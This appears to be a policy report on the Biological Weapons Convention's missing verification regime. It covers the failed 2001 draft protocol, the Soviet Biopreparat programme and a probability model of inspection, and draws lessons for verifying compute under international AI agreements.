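# The Biological Weapons Convention's missing verification regime and its lesson for AI governance

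## The treaty, its missing inspections and the terms of the comparison

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first treaty to abolish an entire category of arms. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. By early 2026 it had 189 parties, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty has no inspectors. Tucker's *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* recounts how member states spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have provided them, until the talks collapsed in July 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Writers on international AI agreements now regularly cite the BWC, mostly as a warning about bans that nobody can check.

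### What the treaty forbids

Article I forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread disease or toxins (the poisonous products of living organisms) for hostile purposes. It also forbids parties to hold any germ or toxin if they cannot justify the kind or the amount by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule is unusual because it depends on purpose rather than on a list of banned organisms. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if the strain or the amount has no peaceful explanation.

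Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, uses the negotiating record to interpret the treaty's terms for permitted purposes. "Prophylactic" covers diagnosis, therapy and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination gear, but not keeping germs for deterrence or retaliation. "Other peaceful purposes" was not clearly defined, but Goldblat assumes it includes scientific experiments.

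A purpose test lets the ban cover engineered organisms that no one had imagined in 1972, without an amendment, whereas a list becomes outdated. Zakaria and Naik (2025) argue in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* that watchlists of pathogens may now give governments false comfort, because a skilled laboratory can turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one.

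The trouble falls on whoever has to check. Governments never agreed how much of any agent is too much for any purpose, and the treaty does not oblige them to declare what they hold. An outsider could find a stock of anthrax, weigh it to the gram and still not know whether it was illegal. The treaty also leaves research unrestricted, and Goldblat suspects that this is because civilian research on dangerous agents looks so much like military research on them. Biology is in this sense dual-use, meaning that the same materials, equipment and skills serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. (A purpose test does not rule out lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar definition and adds lists of chemicals, with threshold quantities, to tell its inspectors where to look.)

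### What it offers instead of inspection

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, while monitoring means only gathering it. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the BWC contains neither the word "verification" nor any mechanism for it. Zakaria and Naik add that the parties have never agreed on what the term would mean for biology.

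The treaty mostly gives its parties a duty to consult and a right to complain. Article V requires them to consult one another when a problem arises. Article VI lets a state that believes another is violating the treaty complain to the UN Security Council, with "all possible evidence", and the Council may then investigate. Article IV requires each government to enforce the ban at home, and Article VII commits the parties to help a state if the Council decides that a violation has endangered it.

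The complaint procedure is weak because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. A proposal during the negotiations that they waive the veto in such cases failed. Few other states have the intelligence services to gather the evidence for a complaint. Goldblat adds that a government under false suspicion has no impartial body that could clear it. UNIDIR reports that, as of 2019, nobody had asked the Council to investigate anything under the treaty.

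The parties have used the treaty's formal multilateral consultation process once. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest that had ravaged potato fields in Matanzas province. The parties met, and both governments were satisfied with how the meeting handled the matter, but it did not settle whether the accusation was true. Since 1986 the parties have also promised to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The commitment is political rather than legal, and many states never file. The declarations are also limited evidence of compliance because no one may check them.

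### Why the negotiators left inspection out

The treaty's lack of inspections was deliberate. Britain first proposed the treaty, and it did not think verification was possible. In 1968 the Foreign Office minister Frederick Mulley told the disarmament committee in Geneva that a fully effective verification system was "beyond the wit of man to devise". He thought other arrangements could still make the treaty safe enough for states to join. The British draft of July 1969 therefore proposed a weaker measure than inspection, in which the UN Secretary-General would investigate complaints of biological weapons use and report to the Security Council.

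The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 it agreed to a ban on biological weapons alone, but only if the verification provisions were removed. The United States and Britain gave them up because a ban without the Soviet Union would have been worth little. UNIDIR, however, describes both superpowers as diluting the British scheme in their negotiations over the text.

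In 1971, a treaty without inspections did not look very risky. Goldblat explains that the negotiators considered biological weapons unpredictable and of limited value in combat, so a country would gain little by cheating. They took the opposite view of chemical weapons, which armies had used and still kept for retaliation, and thought a ban on them would require intrusive checks. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally on 25 November 1969, so the treaty asked the United States to give up very little more.

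France abstained when the General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none in December 1971, partly over the lack of adequate international controls, according to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. France passed a domestic ban the next year but did not join the treaty until 1984.

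Only one of these reasons, the British conviction that no system of checks could work, is really about biology. The others concern how much military value people saw in biological weapons around 1970 and what it took to get the Soviet Union to sign. The distinction matters for any general lesson drawn from the missing inspectorate, because another technology might share the politics but not the technical problem, or the reverse.

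### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's own sponsors, thought biological weapons were worth cheating for. It had run a biological weapons programme since about 1928, and around 1972, the year it signed the ban, its leadership decided to build a second, much more ambitious one (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The new programme was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than those found in nature. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop and publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty. Russian officials have since gone back to calling it defensive.

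The best-known figures for the size of the Soviet programme come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years, who gave them to a committee of the US Congress after he defected. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, puts Biopreparat at roughly 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and the whole programme, including its military side, at over 60,000 people. It also describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax formulation and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. These numbers are testimony and cannot be checked against Soviet documents, which Zilinskas reports are still classified. Zilinskas also reports that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for high-level decisions, so Alibek's count of his own staff deserves more trust than his total. Counts of sites differ as well. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology,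 gives five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, but it includes sites that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries. By any of these counts the programme was enormous, and it ran for about seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

Alibek's account of the smallpox work shows how such a programme could appear to pass a purpose test by giving a peaceful reason for each step. The World Health Organization (WHO) allowed only two laboratories to hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. In the late 1980s Alibek oversaw a plan to move the Moscow collection to Vektor, a Siberian centre that was already doing weapons research on smallpox, so that the official collection would explain the virus's presence there. Scientists would then map its genome, which could be justified as recording the sequence before the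 WHO carried out its plan to destroy the last stocks. They would do most of the genetic engineering on related viruses, such as the one in the smallpox vaccine, and describe it as vaccine development.

Outsiders had one strong hint of the Soviet programme in April and May 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. In March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The two governments discussed the outbreak but did not resolve the dispute, and no one took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The full extent of the programme came out only when senior scientists left, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Alibek in 1992.

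In the late 1960s the US government fed the Soviets false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists notice of a book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that they call this a horrendous mistake. They think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. If so, the lack of inspection harmed both sides, since Washington also had no accepted way to prove that it had closed its programme.

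Biopreparat is good evidence that a state could break this treaty on an industrial scale and expect to get away with it for a long time. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would have caught it, because Alibek's smallpox plan was meant to satisfy the sort of question an inspector would ask.

### The treaties that have inspectors

The BWC is usually contrasted with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and can refer a violator to the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections, can mount a challenge inspection when someone alleges a breach, and oversees the destruction of old stockpiles. The BWC has a support unit of three people (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament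 Regime?*) and carries out no inspections. Part of the difference lies in the object of verification, the thing that a regime counts or inspects. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of material and check whether any is missing. Such accounts tell an inspector very little about bacteria, which can multiply from a trivial vial into a production stock within days. Inspectorates also have failures. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). But the IAEA could then inspect and find Iran in breach of its obligations, whereas nobody had the authority to do the same after Sverdlovsk.

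### The terms on the AI side

Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that an international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification too. Deciding what to verify requires defining a few terms first.

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, a developer starts with more or less random weights, runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the results are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times. The whole computation is called a training run. It produces a file of weights that anyone who obtains it can copy.

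An algorithm is a step-by-step method for doing a computation. Here the word covers an AI model's design and the method for training it. An algorithm can fit in a research paper or in an engineer's memory. A better algorithm may produce an equally capable model with less computation.

Compute is the computing power that all this consumes. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or total arithmetic operations (FLOP), and these measures can be converted into one another. If a developer runs 10,000 chips at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the training run uses 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 million, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true total would be lower.

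Algorithms and weights are somewhat like a vial of bacteria in that they are small, easy to hide and easy to reproduce. Chips look more like the nuclear material that inspectors measure in kilograms. They are manufactured objects that someone has to buy, house and supply with electricity, and in principle someone else can count them. Many writers on AI policy have therefore recommended that an AI agreement verify compute. The rest of this report examines whether the failure in biology supports that recommendation.

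## What the draft protocol would have done and how talks ended in 2001

In 1991 the treaty's parties reopened the question of verification, which the negotiators had closed in 1971. They set up a group of government experts called VEREX (short for "verification experts"), which met in 1992 and 1993 to work out which checks on biological weapons might be technically possible. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation that followed the talks, attributes the renewed interest partly to the discovery that some parties had been running secret weapons programmes.

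VEREX was a technical study rather than a negotiation. Its experts tried to identify every measure that might help, and they reported favourably. In September 1994, a Special Conference of the parties in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol that would strengthen the treaty and improve its implementation.

The United States shaped much of that mandate. It proposed a mandatory regime with off-site and on-site measures, some at short notice, that would cover commercial, academic and government facilities while protecting trade and defence secrets. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), British academics who strongly favoured the protocol, report in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that the conference eventually adopted all of these proposals. They also quote Donald Mahley, the American diplomat whose 2001 speech ended the talks, telling the 1994 conference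 that the new group should consider mandatory declarations and visits to facilities.

The Ad Hoc Group began meeting in 1995, and about 55 countries took part. From July 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a running draft with square brackets around wording that delegations had not agreed. The October 1997 edition includes a note that the draft does not prejudice any delegation's position (UN, 1997). In July 1998 the United States and 28 other countries, most of them Western, called for declarations, visits to facilities, rapid investigations and a small permanent organisation. The final draft contained all four, so the broad design had substantial support three years before the talks ended. The details took much longer, and by 2001 the rolling text had grown to 343 heavily bracketed pages.

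The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock by talking to delegations one at a time and circulating possible compromises. South Africa and the European Union, among others, then asked him for a complete draft, which he released on 30 March 2001. This "composite text" kept most of the wording that delegations had already agreed and filled the gaps with Tóth's own solutions. It had 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices, and was 210 pages long according to the UN's catalogue entry for the *Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* (2001), or 218 according to an American government account.

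Some of Tóth's compromises settled very small disputes, such as which species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, belonged on the list of dangerous agents. He kept one species and dropped another. Many delegations also feared that defining the treaty's key terms would in effect amend the treaty, so he defined "biological weapon" in the words of Article I and left "biological agents" and "hostile purposes" undefined.

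### What governments would have had to declare

Each government would first have reported any offensive weapons programme it had run between 1 January 1946 and the date it became bound by the BWC, along with its biodefence work (research on protection against biological weapons) over the previous ten years. These reports would have been due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect for that government. It would then have filed a declaration by 30 April every year.

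The yearly declaration covered biodefence programmes and the facilities that the drafters considered most relevant to the treaty. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, go through the draft article by article and set out the conditions, or "triggers", that would have obliged a government to declare a site:

- It was a maximum-containment laboratory, the most secure kind, built for the most dangerous germs.
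- It was a high-containment laboratory, one step below that, with more than 100 square metres of working space, and it had made vaccines or certain other products or had genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list.
- It was a containment facility for plant diseases with more than 100 square metres of working space.
- It worked with a listed germ or toxin and combined this with certain production equipment, certain kinds of genetic engineering or certain work on aerosols.
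- It produced vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest-control agents under specified conditions.

Most of these triggers combine an activity with a place or an organism. A hospital laboratory that only identified anthrax in a patient's blood would not have met the condition for listed germs, but a plant growing anthrax in large fermenters probably would have. The draft stated that its list of agents was not exhaustive. The list would have determined what governments had to report, without changing the treaty's purpose test.

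The draft protocol's rules for biodefence were more lenient in some respects. Each government would have summarised its whole programme, but the draft limited how many defence facilities it had to declare and exempted the smaller ones. Declared defence facilities would have reported how much listed material they had held over the year, and the most they had held at any one time, in ranges such as "up to 10 grams" or "10 to 50 grams". The ranges set no legal limit, but other countries could have asked about the reported amounts.

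Several European governments expected to declare only tens of facilities each under the draft protocol, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pearson and colleagues count the short list as an advantage because it would have burdened industry less and focused on the sites that mattered most. It would also have left many capable biological facilities undeclared.

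A government that filed its declarations late would have lost access to other countries' declarations, and could eventually have lost its vote or its right to sit on the organisation's council. The head of the organisation could also have asked a government to declare a site it had left out.

### Visits and questions

Inspectors would then have checked some of the declarations in person. The draft called the routine checks "randomly selected transparency visits", a name that reflects a long argument over their purpose. Some delegations wanted visits to confirm whether declarations were accurate, while others would accept only a general exercise in openness, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. Under Tóth's text, the visits were meant both to increase confidence in the declarations and to make the facilities more transparent.

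The organisation could have made at most 120 visits a year. Between 60 and 90 would have been random visits, and 6 to 30 would have been assistance visits, which a government could request for help with its declarations or for technical advice. Any visits to clear up doubts about a declaration would have counted towards the same limit.

Other limits would have spread the random visits across countries and facilities. A country's chance of receiving a visit rose with the number of facilities it declared, but no country could receive more than seven in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Every country that declared any facilities would have received at least two visits in five years. At the maximum of seven visits a year, a country with 50 declared facilities would have received a visit at each one about once every seven years on average. The guaranteed minimum would also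 have taken up a good part of the visits available each year. If 65 countries declared facilities, meeting the minimum would have required 26 visits a year, whether or not anyone had doubts about those countries.

Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the protocol's random visits. The host would have had 14 days' notice, including the facility's name. The visiting team could have had no more than four people, who would normally have brought only instant cameras, voice recorders, protective gear and personal computers. Only the host could have operated the cameras. The host would also have decided how much of the site the team saw and would have received copies of everything the team recorded. On request, the team could have stayed up to two extra days to give technical assistance. Many large makers of drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt at least until the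 protocol's first review conference, which was due within five years of its entry into force.

A visit on these terms could check whether a declared site roughly matched its declaration. It had little chance of finding a weapons programme that a government had spent two weeks hiding, and no chance if the government had never declared the site. Pearson and colleagues defend the visits as part of a larger system. They compare judging compliance to a jigsaw in which nobody needs every piece, as long as all the pieces plainly come from the same picture. On this view, a cheating government would have to keep its declarations, visits, exports and public record consistent with one another for years, and an inconsistency would eventually appear.

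The draft protocol included a procedure for questioning a country's declaration. Another country, or the head of the organisation, could have raised an "ambiguity, uncertainty, anomaly or omission", first in writing and then at a meeting. If this did not resolve the matter, the head of the organisation could have suggested that the country offer a clarification visit. If it made no offer within 21 days, the council could have voted to impose a visit with seven days' notice. The host would have had the same protections as in a random visit. Countries could also have used the procedure for undeclared sites that they thought another government should have declared.

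### Investigations

Any member could have asked for an investigation if it suspected a breach of the treaty itself. A field investigation would have examined an area where someone might have used a biological weapon or where there had been a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would have examined a particular site. The requesting country would have had to supply details such as the approximate time and place of the suspected breach, and press reports alone would not have counted as evidence of a suspicious outbreak.

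The head of the organisation would have checked that the request was complete. The next step would have depended on a vote of the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, under a rule that varied with the kind of case. The right-hand column below shows how many votes each rule would have required if all 51 members had voted. The number could have been lower in practice, because the draft counted only members present and voting.

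| What the request concerned | Rule | Votes needed out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of a biological weapon on the requesting country's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against | 39 to stop it |
| Alleged use on another country's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes against | 26 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting country's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against | 34 to stop it |
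| Suspicious outbreak on another country's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority votes in favour | 26 to start it |
| A suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a majority votes in favour | 26 to start it |

Under the draft protocol, a country could easily have invited investigators in, but would have found it harder to send them to a neighbour. The drafters were especially cautious about investigating disease outbreaks, presumably because most are natural and investigating one implies an accusation.

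The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 gives some idea of what the rules would have changed. Under the BWC alone, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. Under the composite text, the United States could have requested a field investigation, and a simple majority of the Executive Council could have started one without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union would have had at least 12 hours' notice before a team of up to 30 people arrived, and would have had to let them into the area within 48 hours of arrival. The team could have stayed for 30 days, but entering the nearby military facility would have required a further request and another majority vote.

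A facility investigation would have been shorter and more tightly limited. The host would again have had at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrived in the country, but could have taken up to 108 hours (four and a half days) from that notice to let investigators into the site. The team could have had up to 25 members in no more than two groups, and could have worked for up to 84 consecutive hours unless the host agreed to more.

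Once investigators were inside, they would also have had to negotiate access with the host, which would have had the final decision. They would have started with the least intrusive methods and gone further only as far as their task required. The host could have used "managed access", which means letting inspectors answer their question without seeing everything, for example by covering sensitive equipment or limiting their time in a room. It could have closed particularly sensitive areas unrelated to the investigation, and in a facility investigation it could have refused to allow sampling. In return, it would have been expected to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means.

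Under the draft protocol, a guilty government could have obstructed an investigation without breaking any explicit rule on access. But it would have had to do so in front of the investigators, who would have reported to the council. Members could then have suspended some of the violator's rights, recommended collective measures against it or taken the matter to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. A permanent member could still have vetoed punishment by the Security Council, but it could no longer have used its veto to block an investigation of itself.

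### The organisation

The draft provided for an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, in Geneva or The Hague. All members would have met once a year. An Executive Council would have had 51 member countries serving two-year terms, with seats divided by region, and a Technical Secretariat would have collected the declarations and carried out the visits. The structure came from the chemical weapons regime, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that the two regimes would have been comparable, apart from the chemical inspectors' large task of overseeing the destruction of old stockpiles. The biological draft set more limits on the number of visits and the size of teams, and it offered developing countries more scientific and technical cooperation.

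The protocol would have taken effect 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it, provided that these included a minimum number from each region and that two years had passed since it opened for signature. No single country could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

### The last session

Delegations spent their April and May 2001 session going through Tóth's text, and the session ended with applause, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* by Rissanen (2001), who followed the talks in Geneva for the Acronym Institute. But reports had circulated since April that the United States would not support the text. The Bush administration, which had taken office in January, was reviewing American policy on the protocol and would not state a position until it finished the review.

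The group's final scheduled session opened on 23 July. Tóth told delegations they still had to work on definitions, declarations, visits and other follow-up, transfers of materials and equipment, investigations and the rule for entry into force. Over the first two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries backed the composite text as the basis for a decision. Brazil spoke for 35 of them. Iran and Cuba, previously reluctant, said they were ready to work on the text.

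That was support for finishing the negotiation from Tóth's draft, not necessarily for every clause in it. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) also reports that some diplomats suspected a few delegations had hurried to endorse the text because they expected the United States to block it, which let them look cooperative without being bound by it.

The American statement came on 25 July. Mahley, now head of the US delegation, told the group that the United States could not support the composite text "even with changes" and that more drafting would not help. A senior State Department official said in Washington the same day that the review had found 37 problems, according to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The State Department's Office of International Information Programs published Mahley's speech in *U.S. Says Biological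 Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). His objections were these:

- On-site inspections would not produce useful, accurate or complete information, even if they were as intrusive as physically possible.
- No inventory of relevant facilities could stay complete, because the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model, because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, while almost any sizeable biological facility could turn to weapons work.
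- Random visits to an incomplete list of sites would not deter a cheat, and most would take place in the countries least likely to be cheating.
- The rules on biodefence would expose sensitive American work and still let a hostile government hide its own in places it had no duty to declare.
- Visitors might work out a company's trade secrets, such as its production capacity, even if the host used every protection the text allowed.
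- A host that did shield things from visitors might attract false accusations, which it could refute only at a cost to its business or its security.
- Parts of the text would make it hard for the United States to ratify the protocol.
- Some countries were trying to use the protocol to abolish existing export controls and to obtain trade and development benefits in return for accepting checks.
- The new organisation might compete with existing international bodies and make them less effective.
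- Some delegations wanted to fix the meaning of terms in the BWC, which could narrow the ban.
- Some delegations wanted to restrict investigations of suspicious outbreaks.

Some of Mahley's objections were to what other delegations had asked for, not to Tóth's draft. The draft did not abolish export controls, although it did require governments to report on them, and its definition of a biological weapon repeated the treaty's. His complaint about outbreaks had a firmer basis in the text, since a country would have needed a majority vote to have an outbreak abroad investigated. His objections about detection and secrecy concerned the design itself, and he thought no redrafting could meet them. Nine years later he still held this view of the chemical treaty, calling it an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

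Mahley and the protocol's defenders also judged it by different standards. Mahley considered uncovering illicit activity one of its central objectives and asked whether it could do that. Pearson and colleagues replied that this was not in the 1994 mandate, which was to strengthen the treaty, and they compared the draft with the BWC as it stood. Someone could accept most of what Mahley said about detection and still think the protocol would improve on the existing treaty. But Mahley thought it carried real risks for American companies and biodefence, so a small improvement was not enough for him.

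### The decision not to go on without Washington

Most delegations had expected the United States to reject the text, but not to reject any further attempt to negotiate a protocol along these lines. Japan, Canada and South Africa expressed regret within hours. Cuba was angrier and accused the United States of holding the rest of the world hostage. The European Union said the next day that it did not share the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

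In theory, the other countries could have continued without the United States. Sixty-five countries would have been enough to bring a protocol into force, although the Ad Hoc Group was supposed to adopt its report, including the draft protocol, by consensus. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change offered a recent precedent, since other governments were still pursuing it after the Bush administration had rejected it. But by the end of the session's second week, delegations had decided that they would not "do a Kyoto". Many said privately that an agreement would mean little without the country that had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, so that the protocol's inspections would have covered only its supporters.

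Tóth consulted about thirty delegations and reported on 3 August that the overwhelming majority still supported his text as the basis for a protocol. But they did not think they could finish it without American participation, and some thought that trying would do harm.

The group spent its last two weeks trying to write a report on its work. By 16 August delegations had agreed on a paragraph stating that the group had not fulfilled its mandate and that the mandate "remains in force". They could not agree on how to describe the current session. Cuba and Iran wanted the report to name the United States, and the United States refused. Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested the phrase "one delegation", but this did not settle the matter. Tóth finally proposed a report containing only the paragraph on the mandate. Western countries were ready to accept it, but several members of the Non-Aligned Movement,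 a large group of mostly developing countries, thought it was not enough. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without a report.

### The Review Conference

The treaty's Fifth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, now had to decide the future of the mandate. John Bolton, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, led the American delegation. He began by naming countries that the United States believed were violating the treaty. The United States later insisted that the final declaration mention non-compliance, but Iran and others objected to the American wording.

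Delegates nevertheless agreed on much of the rest. The draft declaration called on governments to make treaty violations a crime under national law, support the World Health Organization's disease surveillance, set up a code of conduct for scientists who work with dangerous microbes, and contribute to an international team to help with outbreaks. The United States had proposed all of these measures on the first day, and none of them involved inspections.

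Late in the afternoon of 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed formally ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The parties would instead meet once a year to review any measures the conference had agreed and consider new ones, and could call in groups of experts. No other country supported ending the mandate. Bolton told reporters that his delegation had signalled the move for weeks. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* quotes a European official as saying that the proposal came "out of the blue". The official noted that the Americans had not mentioned it at a meeting of Western countries earlier that day. A State Department official replied that the conference was already in trouble over non-compliance and technology transfers, and that European and Non-Aligned countries had used the proposal as an excuse to end the conference.

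The final declaration needed consensus, which was no longer possible. The delegates suspended the conference until November 2002. *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) describes this step as unprecedented. The delegates had not ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate or arranged for the group to meet again.

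## Why biological weapons work is hard to detect by inspection

Mahley's case against the draft protocol was mostly about detection. His argument has several premises, and some are much better than others.

### Mahley's premises

Mahley argued that the relevant American sites were too numerous and changeable to list, and that almost any of them could switch to weapons work. He considered chemical weapons plants easier to recognise. He also argued that random visits would reach only some of the sites on an already partial list, a problem he called "twice-removed randomness". A shorter list of the most worrying sites would not help, because a government that wanted to cheat could use a site that was not on it.

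In the speech that International Information Programs published, Mahley explained why chemistry is different. Economics limits production of chemical weapons ingredients to a small number of plants, and these need recognisable infrastructure because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Governments could therefore declare every such plant, and one missing from the list would be suspicious in a way that an undeclared brewery would not.

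Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, points out in *The BWC Protocol* that an attacker needs only a small amount of a biological agent, so a covert programme might occupy a single room. A government also no longer has to keep a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant after deciding to attack. Inspectors who came before that decision would correctly conclude that the plant was legitimate.

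The number of sites is a strong argument in the case of the United States but a weaker one for a country with little biotechnology. The argument about diversion is only about what a building could do, but a military programme also has to develop weapons, test them and prepare someone to use them, which leaves more to find. The complaint about random visits is partly about the draft's rules, since negotiators had chosen to spread the visits across countries instead of concentrating them where suspicion was greatest. The contrast with chemistry is the best argument because it explains why an incomplete list does so much more damage in biology.

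### What random visits could find

A simple calculation shows how much is lost by sampling a partial list. Suppose a country has one illicit site. Let *d* be the share of relevant sites that the government declares, *v* the share of declared sites that inspectors visit each year, and *q* the probability that inspectors at the illicit site recognise what is going on. If the site is on the list, inspectors have a chance of *vq* of catching it in any one year, and a chance of (1 − *vq*)<sup>*t*</sup> of missing it for *t* years running. The probability of detection within *t* years is therefore:

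*d*[1 − (1 − *vq*)<sup>*t*</sup>]

In a hypothetical example, a government declares 5% of its relevant sites, inspectors visit 10% of those each year, and they have a 20% chance of recognising illicit work when they see it. A declared illicit site then has a 2% chance of being discovered each year, or about 18% over ten years. But an illicit site has only a 5% chance of being declared, so its overall chance of being discovered within ten years is about 0.9%.

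| Change to the invented example | Chance of detection in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Inspectors visit every declared site every year | 4.5% |
| Inspectors always recognise illicit work | 3.3% |
| The government declares every relevant site, and inspectors visit 10% of them a year | 18% |
| The government keeps the illicit site off the list | 0% |

The chance of detection can never exceed *d*, the share of relevant sites that are declared. If only 5% are declared, even perfect inspections of those sites every year would leave a 95% chance of missing the illicit one. Raising *d* helps much more, but it also requires more visits. Visiting 10% of all relevant sites takes 20 times as many visits as visiting 10% of the sites declared in that example. The composite text would have allowed at most seven random visits per country each year. In a country with 5,000 relevant sites, 50 of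 them declared, the chance of detection over ten years would then be about 0.25%, with *q* still at 20%.

Even these figures overstate the chance of detection, for two reasons. They rest on the assumption that a cheating government chooses its site without regard to the list of declared sites, when it would surely prefer an undeclared one. They also treat each visit as an independent chance to detect cheating, although a host that fools one team could probably fool the next in the same way.

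Mahley also made the bolder claim that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful information. By the formula, if governments declared everything and inspectors visited every site every year, a 20% chance of recognition would produce an 89% chance of detection over ten years. For Mahley to be right, *q* must be close to zero, or repeated visits must add very little to the first. His speech gives no evidence for either, beyond reporting that the American government had studied the question.

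Low detection rates also make a clean record almost useless as evidence of compliance. Suppose another government thinks there is a 20% chance that the country is cheating. If ten years of visits had a 0.9% chance of detecting cheating and found nothing, that estimate should fall only to 19.9%. This supports Mahley's statement that the protocol would not increase confidence in compliance, at least for random visits.

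### What a tip-off changes

The draft protocol also provided for investigations of particular places, and these do not depend on the list. Let *s* be the probability that outside information leads to an investigation of the right site at some point in the ten years, and *r* the probability that the investigators recognise the illicit work. If *P* is the chance of detection through random visits, and the two routes are independent, the combined chance is:

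1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *sr*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a defector, a satellite image or a trade record leads investigators to the site, and that they then recognise the work half the time because they know what to look for. The chance of detection rises from 0.9% to about 16%. Doubling the number of random visits would then add less than one percentage point, while raising the chance of a useful tip-off from 30% to 40% would add about five.

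A programme's size also affects its chance of discovery. If a programme had 40 sites, Alibek's count for Biopreparat, and each independently had a 0.9% chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one. The sites would not really be independent, since one government would be hiding all of them, and the chance would be zero if it kept every site off the list. Still, an industrial programme gives inspectors many more chances than a single room, and it employs thousands of people who might talk.

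In his speech, Mahley mainly criticized declarations and routine visits. He said little against investigations prompted by evidence, and even complained that some delegations wanted to restrict investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Ward reports that both camps within the American government wanted a strong mechanism for challenging a suspected violator, but disagreed about how extensive the accompanying routine declarations and visits should be.

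### Distinguishability and integration

Most of the difficulty is in *q*, the chance that inspectors recognise what they see. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a general account of why this chance varies between technologies. They note that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why some arms control agreements succeed and others fail. They propose two separate properties to explain the difference.

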